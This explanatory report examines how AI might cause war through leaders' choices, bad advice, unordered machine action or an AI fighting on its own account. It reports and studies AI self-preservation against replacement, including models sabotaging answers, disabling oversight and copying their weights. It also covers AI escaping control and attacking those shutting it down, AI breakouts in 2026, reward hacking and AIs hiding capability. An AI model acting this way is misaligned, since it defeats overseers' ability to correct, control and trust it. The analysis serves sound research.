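# Could AI start a war? The evidence, and what experts say about when

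## What it would mean for AI to start an armed conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognising objects in images, forecasting events, planning and writing. Armed forces already use it to sort military intelligence, propose targets and steer drones. Most debate about military AI concerns how armies fight wars that have already begun. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that scholars and governments have neglected the separate question of whether AI could bring about a war. International talks on military AI have dealt mainly with weapons, and rarely with the software that might inform a government's decision to fight.

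The phrase "AI starts a war" covers very different events, such as a president attacking because he trusts his country's AI to win quickly, or a drone firing without orders. This section distinguishes four routes by who or what makes the decisive choice.

### Four routes to armed conflict

Leaders may choose war because they believe AI will help them win quickly. A government might believe that its AI-guided missiles and cyber forces can eliminate a rival's leadership within an hour, and attack while it thinks the advantage lasts. People would still make the decision, and the AI would not have to work as they expect. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors have often attacked because a new technology persuaded them that victory would be fast. In 1914, German leaders trusted their railways and industry to help them beat France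 quickly and free the army to fight Russia, but Germany lost after four years of war and 10 million deaths. The commentary also cites the United States in Vietnam and Iraq and, more tentatively, Russia in Ukraine in 2022. These cases were chosen because they fit, and the commentary acknowledges that some wars begin with no hope of a quick win, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

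Analysts often associate this danger with the rivalry between the United States and China. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine how competition to build human-level AI may affect stability between the two countries. Panellists convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating that competition as a simple race, but also warned that limited transparency and the spread of AI into military systems could make miscalculation more likely.

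AI advice can also mislead leaders who don't want to fight. During a border crisis, a decision-support system (software that assesses, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person) might classify a neighbour's military exercise as preparation for an invasion and put the chance of attack at 90%. The prime minister might then decide to strike first, relying on the system's assessment. Erskine and Miller give two reasons why leaders might trust such an assessment too much. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The other is that language models write fluent prose, which users easily mistake for the product of reasoned judgement. Erskine and Miller admit that their forecast of how AI will be used in decisions on war is still speculative. They base it partly on similar uses, such as systems for predicting enemy attacks that a security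 consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested.

A machine could also take a military action that nobody ordered. For example, two rival navies might send uncrewed submarines into the same strait. If one passes too close, the other's software could classify the approach as an attack and fire a torpedo. Erskine and Miller mention volatile encounters between uncrewed vehicles, and automatic replies to cyberattacks, as ways a state could in effect let a machine start a war. In the submarine example, the software makes the decisive choice in the narrow sense that no person picked the target at that moment. But an officer activated the submarine, and officials approved its rules for firing.

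Finally, an AI outside human control might use force. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) might copy itself to computers that its developers cannot reach, break into the control network of a drone fleet and attack the people trying to shut it down. The AI would make the decisive choice. Unlike a navy's submarine, it would have no commander who could recall it and no government that had to answer to other states for what it did.

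Experts disagree about whether this possibility deserves attention. Erskine and Miller set it aside because they think fear of future AI distracts from the risk that leaders will cede decisions to current systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and found much more concern about loss of control (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

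### When violence becomes armed conflict

A committee of the International Law Association (2010) found that international law has generally replaced the word "war" with the broader term "armed conflict". The change was practical, because a state can always deny that it is at war by calling its attack a police action or self-defence, but whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts.

The legal threshold for an armed conflict between states is low. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), such a conflict exists once one state resorts to armed force against another. There is no minimum duration or number of deaths, and an attack counts even if the other state doesn't respond. However, the force must be attributable to a state, and it must be a hostile act, which excludes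 mistakes and acts by individuals who exceed their authority.

The law marks when fighting between states begins, but researchers who count conflicts also require a minimum number of deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records an armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, fight over government or territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It classifies a conflict as a war when those deaths reach 1,000 in a year. Correlates of War, an older American data project, also uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths and requires sustained combat between sides that both have forces able to fight.

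If border patrols exchange fire and withdraw, the incident may legally count as an armed conflict, but it is not a war, and UCDP would not list it as a conflict if it caused fewer than 25 deaths. Some clashes do not meet even the legal definition. The ICRC gives the example of a coast guard that meets resistance when it tries to board another state's vessel over suspected illegal fishing.

Whether a cyber operation starts an armed conflict depends on its effects. Experts generally accept that one with physical effects like those of a bombing would. The law is unsettled on operations that only disable digital infrastructure. The case is weaker for an intrusion that only copies files, because it disables nothing.

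A state that launches a single strike by mistake has not committed a hostile act in the ICRC's sense, even if the strike kills people. If the victim believes the strike was intentional and bombs the launch site, that response is deliberate, and the conflict may begin with it. It is harder to classify an attack by a weapon that works as designed but chooses a target its owners would never have chosen, because they did not intend the attack but did decide to field the weapon.

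Most conflicts stay below the level of war. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in data going back to 1946. Eight were between states, and only 13 of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths.

An AI that fights on its own behalf fits these definitions badly. It is not a state, and although the law also recognises conflicts with non-state parties, the ICRC looks for an organised force, with signs such as a command structure and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire, and for a level of violence that a single attack would almost never reach. UCDP describes an organised group as a group of people. Such an AI could therefore do enormous harm without starting an armed conflict under these definitions, unless a government mistook its attack for a rival state's and struck that state.

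### The chain of conditions

A machine can start a war without orders only if five conditions all hold. These conditions take different forms depending on whether the machine belongs to a military or has escaped human control.

| Condition | A machine takes a military action nobody ordered | An AI outside human control uses force |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can find a target and attack it | The system can plan, avoid shutdown and operate weapons or damage vital infrastructure |
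| Access to weapons or networks | Its owners have armed it or linked it to weapons | It breaks into military or industrial networks, or people connect it to them |
| Trigger | A false alarm, a rival's manoeuvre or a cyberattack | A goal that force would serve, such as preventing shutdown |
| Failure of the human check | Nobody has the time, the radio link or the inclination to stop it | Monitors miss the behaviour, or operators cannot switch the system off |
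| An opponent who responds with force | A rival state takes the act as deliberate and shoots back | A state fights the AI, or blames another state and attacks it |

If any one of these conditions is missing, AI does not start an armed conflict. An unarmed submarine cannot fire, however badly its software misjudges an approach. An operator can also prevent a conflict by cancelling the launch, and a government can prevent one by accepting an apology over a hotline. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount how several AI models broke out of their limits in July and August 2026 and acted on real computer systems. The models had the skill and network access to break in, and the limits around them failed. But they had no weapons, and the response was a demand for investigations, so these were security incidents rather than armed conflicts.

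The probability of the whole chain is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of the five conditions had a 50% chance once the earlier ones held, the chain would have a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That figure is only an illustration, and a similar calculation based on peacetime estimates would probably be too low, because a crisis makes several of the conditions more likely at once. In a crisis, false alarms are more dangerous, commanders allow their weapons more freedom, operators have less time, and the other side already expects an attack.

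War can start without such a chain if leaders choose it because of AI or follow bad advice from AI. Their own order replaces the trigger and the failed check, so a ban on autonomous weapons would do little to reduce either danger.

### Terms

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This closely follows the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to review. Countries have not agreed on a definition, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the American one depends on the operator's role and not on how advanced the technology is, so old weapons can qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably qualified.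 The Altius, a newer drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which makes it semi-autonomous when used that way. An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two categories because it picks its own targets while a person watches and can step in.

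*Nuclear command and control* (often written NC3) means the sensors, communications and procedures governments use to receive warning of nuclear weapons, order their use and release them. Erskine and Miller distinguish three ways AI could affect a nuclear decision: a state could let AI decide, leaders could use it as an input, or it could shift the nuclear balance, changing what leaders think they must do. They find almost no interest anywhere in letting AI decide. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a "human in the loop", which means that no action follows unless a person starts it, but the promise does not cover the quality of the information that person receives.

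*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, from threats to conventional force to the use of nuclear weapons. AI could escalate a war that people started for ordinary reasons, and this may be more likely than AI starting a new one.

*Loss of control* is a state in which AI systems act outside human control and, in some surveys' definitions, people cannot regain it. It can be gradual and nonviolent. Some respondents to the IST survey described people handing tasks over to software, losing the skills to do them and no longer noticing what the software does. The survey question was about the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years and did not mention weapons or war.

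*Human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence*, or ASI, far surpasses them in all domains. Surveys define these terms differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass humans in all of them. They treated autonomy, the degree to which a system acts independently, as separate from capability. Since a very capable system may still follow orders and even a simple one can fire by mistake, a forecast for human-level AI is not a forecast for loss of control, and still less for war.

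### What each kind of evidence can show

A sound theoretical argument can show that a route to war is coherent and which assumptions it needs, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments show tendencies, such as whether language models or people in a simulated crisis lean towards force, under rules that the experimenters wrote and with no lives at stake. Field observation shows how much military work already passes through software and how much time people have to check it. Past cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often, since nobody knows how many similar failures stayed secret or how many systems worked as intended. Surveys show what respondents believe. The IST team recruited its respondents through professional networks, received 111 completed answers after 350 invitations, and warns that people who already cared about AI policy may be overrepresented. Its results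 are good evidence of what that part of Washington thought in the middle of 2026, but much weaker evidence of what AI will do.

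## Theories of how AI could lead governments to war

### Why governments fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war kills people and destroys wealth. The two sides usually end a war with some division of whatever they fought over, and both would have been better off if they had agreed on that division beforehand. An explanation of a war must therefore show both what the two governments wanted, such as the same island, and why they could not reach a deal that both preferred to fighting.

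Suppose that states A and B both want a territory worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. Each then expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Each side will accept any share above 40, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better than war for both. The width of that range, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs.

Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose A's generals know that new AI targeting software has raised their chance of victory to 80%, while B still believes the odds are even. A now expects 70 from war and demands at least that much, while B demands at least 40. The demands add up to 110, but the territory is worth only 100. A could reveal the software, but then B might learn to defeat it. B might also suspect a bluff, since a weak A would make the same claim.

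Even when both sides have complete information, a deal can fail because one of them cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10. Both expect AI to raise A's chance of victory from 50% to 80% next year. A would then accept no less than 70, leaving B at most 30, whereas B can expect 40 from fighting today. B therefore has a reason to attack now, even if it is content with the present division and knows that A has no plans to invade.

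The example ignores what each state gets from the territory before the shift. If the two states share the territory evenly at first, and half of its value comes before the shift, B gets 25 from the early years and up to 15 from the later ones, for a total of up to 40, the same as from war. If the shift came any later, B would do better to wait.

A could remove B's motive to fight by committing never to take more than 55. B would keep 45, more than it expects from fighting, and A would get 55 instead of the 40 it expects from a war today. But B would have to believe the promise, even though A could get 70 or more next year by threatening to fight. A treaty with inspectors might make the promise credible. In RAND's collection on the race to human-level AI, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspection would be difficult. The same algorithms can manage supply chains and coordinate drone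 swarms, so inspectors would have to examine military and industrial secrets to tell the two uses apart.

The costs of war determine how large a shift is dangerous. B gains by attacking only if A's expected improvement, 30 points in the example, exceeds the two sides' combined costs, which are 20. If AI reduced each side's costs from 10 to 2, a shift of just over 4 points would be enough. If both states had nuclear weapons and war would cost each of them 60, B would expect −10 from fighting, so no shift could make attacking worthwhile.

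Fearon also considered prizes that the two sides cannot divide, but he thought these rarely explained a war, because one side can usually compensate the other. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that very rapid AI progress might, in principle, create new disputes of this kind, such as one over sole control of the first superintelligence. The post also warns that leaders may make large errors when technology changes faster than they can understand its strategic implications. Fearon's theory does not cover such errors, because it assumes that governments calculate correctly from what they know.

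### Six hypotheses about AI and major war

In July 2025 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. According to RAND's summary, they concluded that the six scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. These reasons apply more to some of the scenarios than to others.

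AI might shift the balance of power so far that leaders see new opportunities for conquest. In his RAND essay, Fearon doubts that such a shift would be sudden, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through factories, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. The best software also doesn't guarantee victory. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a RAND analysis in which 300 autonomous fighter jets, each able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, lose to 950 cheaper drones. The result follows from a formula the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War, which defines a force's strength as its quality times the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500. By this reasoning, a country that can manufacture more weapons could beat one with better algorithms.

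Leaders might start a preventive war because they fear a rival's future AI. This is B's motive in the bargaining example. It is also the most disputed of the six theories.

AI could also make governments expect to lose less by attacking, because robots would replace some of the soldiers who would otherwise die. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders and other experts, who warned that AI could lower the political costs of war and normalise "riskless warfare". In the bargaining example, if war costs each side only 2, both still do better with a deal that gives A between 48 and 52, but that range is so narrow that a small misjudgement could prevent agreement. However, a state that attacks a great power risks its cities and economy as well as its robots. Mueller expects wars between great powers to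 remain the easiest to deter because their costs are so obviously high. The hypothesis is more convincing for strikes on weak countries that cannot retaliate.

If AI causes economic upheaval, a government might start a conflict abroad to deflect anger at home. Fearon's basic model doesn't cover this case, because it treats each state as a single actor, whereas here the leader gains from a war that harms the country. But in his essay, Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective, spread distrust and weaken societies' ability to act together, which would presumably make it harder to mobilise them for war.

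A machine might start or worsen a crisis by taking military action through an accident or a loss of control. Mueller argues in his RAND essay that the historical evidence is strongly against the idea that wars start by accident. On this view, even when an incident kills people, war follows only if a government decides to fight over it. He sets aside the possibility that AI takes large-scale control of military forces and starts wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

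Finally, decision-support systems might give leaders false or very hawkish advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify human blind spots, accelerate escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis. The evidence on this hypothesis now includes real events as well as experiments with language models. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts how American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report about its cargo. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* disagrees about the nuclear danger because legal limits and politics leave the decision to people. That argument, like the promises to keep a human in the loop, does not address Slovic and Lin's concern about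 what those people will believe.

Mueller calls preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the race for human-level AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, provides a framework of the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. It examines whether states would go to war if the most enthusiastic forecasters are right that advanced AI will radically alter the balance of power.

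### Preventive attack in the race to advanced AI

A preventive attack on an AI programme might not look like the start of a war. According to Mueller, the attacker could fire missiles at data centres, but it could also hack the models, sabotage the power supply or assassinate researchers. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against rivals' nuclear programmes. He argues that an attack would happen only if AI gave leaders a motive and deterrence failed.

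Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks both could happen quickly. A government might believe that its rival was about to build AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons, and feel compelled to strike even on incomplete information. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up ways to talk to each other, but Brundage expects AI to transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

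Mueller assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb human-level AI once it arrives. That would give a fearful state time to respond in ways other than war. He also questions whether China would want to attack American AI projects. Its leaders might prefer to let the Americans develop human-level AI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, destroying American laboratories would be self-defeating. But he admits that desperation can override such calculations, as it did when Japan went to war with the United States in 1941. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter most, even if those beliefs are wrong.

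In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a condition in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. In the bargaining example, MAIM gives B a way to stop A's rise that is less destructive than war.

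The proposal works only if sabotage remains less damaging than war, and critics doubt it would. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Mueller's essay raises practical problems with this kind of deterrence. MAIM works only if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable, but American projects are numerous, dispersed and mostly privately owned, and their owners have strong reasons to protect them. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state would gladly give up its own weaker AI sector to cripple its rival's. A saboteur who expects to stay anonymous is even harder to deter.

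MAIM also requires governments to know how advanced their rivals' AI is. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that AI progress cannot be counted as missiles can, because it is hidden in data, code and private computer clusters. Brundage is more hopeful, because advanced chips come from a few factories and large data centres are hard to conceal, so outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has. But he accepts that they cannot easily tell what the chips are being used for. A government could therefore bomb a data centre that was training a harmless model, or fail to stop the training of a dangerous one.

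RAND researchers have since explored other responses. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it can survive whichever way the race goes, instead of trying to win or slow the race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games. When he adds dangers that all players share, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, rivals may have reason to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

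Fearon argues that coming second in the AI race would not justify a preventive attack if the state with the most advanced AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His argument holds only if nuclear forces can survive an attack that uses AI.

### Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear powers deter one another mainly through *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They keep some weapons on submarines or mobile launchers so that an attacker will struggle to find and destroy them. If AI could locate all of these weapons by combining data from satellites, undersea sensors and intercepted signals, an attacker might hope to destroy them and escape retaliation.

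Fearon thinks this is unlikely. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. For example, if an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one survived, and a single weapon could destroy a city.

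The defender would also adapt. Fearon says it could use decoys, move its weapons at random, isolate command computers more strictly from outside networks, and even put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy navies could not reach them. Better missile defences would not make the attacker safe, because an opponent could smuggle small bombs into the country or use underwater drones. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

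Pruet and colleagues are less confident that defenders would have time to adapt. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of advances. The US Navy is building its twelve Columbia-class submarines to stay hidden for decades. In this scenario, before the last of them deployed, the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of the submarines' service. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that sensors will improve much faster than ways of hiding from them.

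A 2018 RAND report, described in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), argued that a system for tracking a country's nuclear launchers is destabilising once that country believes it works, even if it is imperfect. A nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that already works. A government that fears for its launchers may build more of them or put them on higher alert. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries sure of their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

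Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks leaders are unlikely to launch a planned attack because their odds have improved somewhat, but he worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He also doesn't claim that nuclear weapons rule out war between great powers. In his view, they turn it from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. AI could help start such a contest even if every submarine stayed hidden.

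### Flash war

A *flash war* is one that automated systems start or escalate before people can understand what is happening and intervene. The name alludes to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. For example, one country's drones might jam a radar that had locked onto them. The other country's software might classify the jamming as the start of an attack and fire on the drones' base, and the base's defences might then automatically fire back. The two countries would be exchanging fire without either government having decided to, even though every system had followed its rules.

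The idea predates today's language models. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war in May 2024 that ended with Chinese and American leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange. In their story neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and even the leaders weren't completely sure what had caused the war. Brundage's definition also includes people who rely too heavily on AI recommendations. He argues that in past crises leaders had at least a little time to communicate and judge each other's intentions, whereas with machines that time could run out before a hotline call got through. In 2025 he saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare. The problem could grow as more machines are involved. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, told 80,000 Hours that he expects warfare to shift over the next several decades towards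 swarms of autonomous drones in the air, at sea and on land.

The comparison with financial markets fits cyberattacks better than physical weapons. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second and never run out, but missiles take time to fly, ships take days to arrive, and launchers need reloading. Mueller's argument about accidental wars applies here too. Software may fight the first exchange, but governments must then decide whether to continue. They can stop without much embarrassment if the exchange has destroyed only drones.

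Other critics question how much of war armies will be able to automate. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) criticizes futurists for imagining "the weapons of tomorrow in the wars of today", and argues that war's complexity hinders ambitious automation. The evidence for rapid escalation is also thin. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that researchers had explored claims about AI and deterrence mainly through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, which are better for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

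These objections are stronger against a flash war fought entirely by machines than against a short burst of automated violence that kills a ship's crew. After such a burst, leaders would have time to think, but they would be deciding whether to retaliate for hundreds of deaths, and each side would probably blame the other.

### AI as a stabiliser

AI could make war less likely by giving governments better information. If it helped both sides accurately estimate who would win a war and what each would lose, they would be less likely to make incompatible demands. Better early warning could also help officials recognise a false alarm and wait before retaliating. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

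Kreps builds on this idea in the RAND collection, arguing that great powers stumble into crises mainly because they misread each other. She also argues that the most dangerous period is the one before human-level AI arrives, when governments don't know what AI their rivals have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving through this period quickly, with enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress, might therefore be safer than moving slowly. Once human-level AI existed, governments could use it to simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. If rival governments got similar results, they would have a common starting point for diplomacy.

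Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion about speed, arguing that companies and countries neglect safety when they hurry. His disagreement with Kreps depends partly on whether competitors in a race can be open about their progress. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it, and that secret, half-finished systems would add to the confusion.

*AI prediction services and risks of war* doubts that better forecasting would leave governments with fewer secrets. States want to avoid war, but they also want a better deal, so they have a reason to make themselves hard for rivals to predict. When satellites made military bases visible, states found new kinds of secrecy and espionage. Fearon adds that there is no good way to check an AI's forecast of whether, say, a war over Taiwan would turn nuclear, because there have been no comparable wars to test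 it on. An AI's good record on elections or oil prices would be little evidence that its forecast of such a war is reliable.

Fearon sees some other ways AI could favour peace. Attackers have to cross open ground, so better surveillance and targeting may help defenders more, as drones helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. And if each side suspects the other has hacked its systems, neither can be sure a complex attack will work, which is a reason not to launch one. He calls this second effect only a mild force for peace, and it would disappear if one side could reliably clean its own networks while disabling its enemy's.

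Even perfect information would not solve the commitment problem. In the bargaining example, B attacks because it correctly predicts that AI will raise A's chance of victory to 80%. If B had expected the odds to stay even, it would not have attacked, at least until the shift came. Better forecasts can therefore prevent wars caused by misjudgement, but they can also make preventive wars more likely unless the rising power can make its promises credible.

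## Theories of an AI system fighting humans on its own account

In the theories above, governments fight and AI affects their reasons for fighting, but an AI could also be one of the sides. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory to a war between an AI and humans. He counts any large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal as war, so an AI would not need a state to wage one.

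The argument that AI systems could fight humans on their own account depends on four premises. The systems would pursue lasting goals, those goals would conflict with people's, the systems would have enough power to win or at least to bargain, and force would serve them better than any alternative.

### From goals to violence

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) counts a system as having a goal if its actions tend to bring about a particular state of the world. The system doesn't have to be conscious. A chess program has a goal in this sense, but only for one game. Conflict with people would probably require goals that persist for months and across many tasks. AI companies have a commercial reason to build systems with such goals, because software that needs new instructions every hour replaces less labour.

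An AI system's goals might differ from people's because developers cannot simply write them in. Instead, developers reward behaviour during training, and many different goals can produce the rewarded behaviour. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that researchers rewarded for hitting balloons along the course of a video-game boat race. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to keep circling in a small lagoon, hitting balloons. Another AI learned to collect apples and shields in a game with monsters. When the researchers removed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, though they no longer had any use.

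An AI could come into conflict with humans without hating them, even if its developers chose its goal correctly. An AI that runs a steel company to maximise output could use more electricity, and it cannot produce steel after someone switches it off. Resources, power and continued operation help with almost any goal, a pattern researchers call *instrumental convergence*. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that resistance to shutdown follows only under certain assumptions, such as a fixed objective that makes no allowance for authorised changes. A different objective could favour cooperation. In a 2023 review quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

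Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of intermediate power. A weak system would threaten nobody, and one vastly stronger than humanity would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The AI side in a war could be a single system, a swarm of identical copies or a large corporation run by AIs. He doesn't think it would need a government, since most wars today are civil wars, and a guerrilla campaign inside a state with weak institutions requires less coordination than an invasion.

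The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because war is destructive and most disputes end without one. Salib and Goldstein base their defence on the law. An AI is its company's property, and the company gains by replacing an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI can therefore expect to be shut down or reprogrammed however well it behaves, so threats of further punishment do little to deter it. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the opponent gets 0. Both sides attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

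Rendall and colleagues describe a less bleak situation, in which both sides might prefer to cooperate but each fears that the other will strike first. Reassurance could prevent this kind of conflict, but it would be useless in the bleaker situation, where a peaceful opponent is an easier target.

Experiments give some support to the idea that AI systems resist replacement. In two studies that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight and copied what appeared to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other servers. In at least one of the studies, however, the models were pursuing goals that the researchers had given them for the test. None of the models used force, and a system that can hide, copy itself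 or comply has much easier and safer options than war.

### Why bargaining might fail

Goldstein argues that if all this leads to a dispute, the usual reasons to expect a settlement are weaker when one side is an AI. His first reason is that poor information can make the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. If both sides thought the odds were even, a deal would be possible, as in the earlier example. But many people might assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool, and so feel certain of winning. They would then demand at least 80. If the AI still put its chances at 50%, it would demand at least 40, and the two demands would add up to 120, more than the 100 available.

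Errors like this would be hard to correct before the fighting. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its odds of winning a war, and AI systems can behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training. There has also never been a war of this kind to learn from, and some weapons, such as germs and poison gas, would not affect software. Goldstein accepts that both sides could be uncertain and still agree on the odds. But he expects them to disagree, because they may analyse evidence differently and because bluffing works better when nobody can measure the bluffer's strength.

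Shifts in power create a further problem. Like state B in the earlier example, humanity would face a rival that is likely to be stronger next year and cannot credibly promise restraint. Goldstein expects AI to gain strength as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps by improving itself. He considers the jumps especially dangerous because they leave less room to renegotiate than gradual change does. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, just as a country that gives up high ground is easier to attack.

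Finally, the two sides would lack the shared conventions that keep many wars limited. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often coordinate without speaking by stopping at obvious lines, such as a river, a coast, or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that escalates gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by choosing limited war only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

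Conventions about cities, civilians and borders can give states confidence that an enemy will limit its attacks. A government may spare enemy cities because it wants its own spared. An AI might have no cities or civilians to protect, and no border where an army could stop. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so people could not bomb them without killing their own neighbours. This part of the argument is more about how destructive a war would become than whether one would start. It may also overstate the difference between the two sides, because AI depends on chips, power stations and cables, and the two sides could agree to spare some of each other's infrastructure.

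### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce errors about strength, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how the systems work internally, and war games. But Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that if people would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, every highly capable AI would do better by appearing weaker, even one that shared people's goals. In his model, when hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide and the tests don't show which AIs are highly capable.

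To prevent sudden shifts in power, Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and stopping AI systems from improving one another. This might work while people still control development. But a country that adopted a cap on its own would risk falling behind its rivals, and an AI already strong enough to bargain would have reason to resist a cap.

Goldstein suggests making it easier to keep a war limited by creating similarities between the two sides. People could separate military from civilian AIs, publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a computing cluster, or give AI a territory of its own, such as Antarctica. Both sides could recognise and respect the border of an AI state, but the territory would also give the AI a base and resources, and the AI could still keep copies of itself elsewhere. Goldstein also suggests citizenship for AIs, or a democratic AI state,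 because democracies rarely fight each other. But that record comes entirely from human societies, and AI citizens might soon outnumber human ones because AIs can copy themselves.
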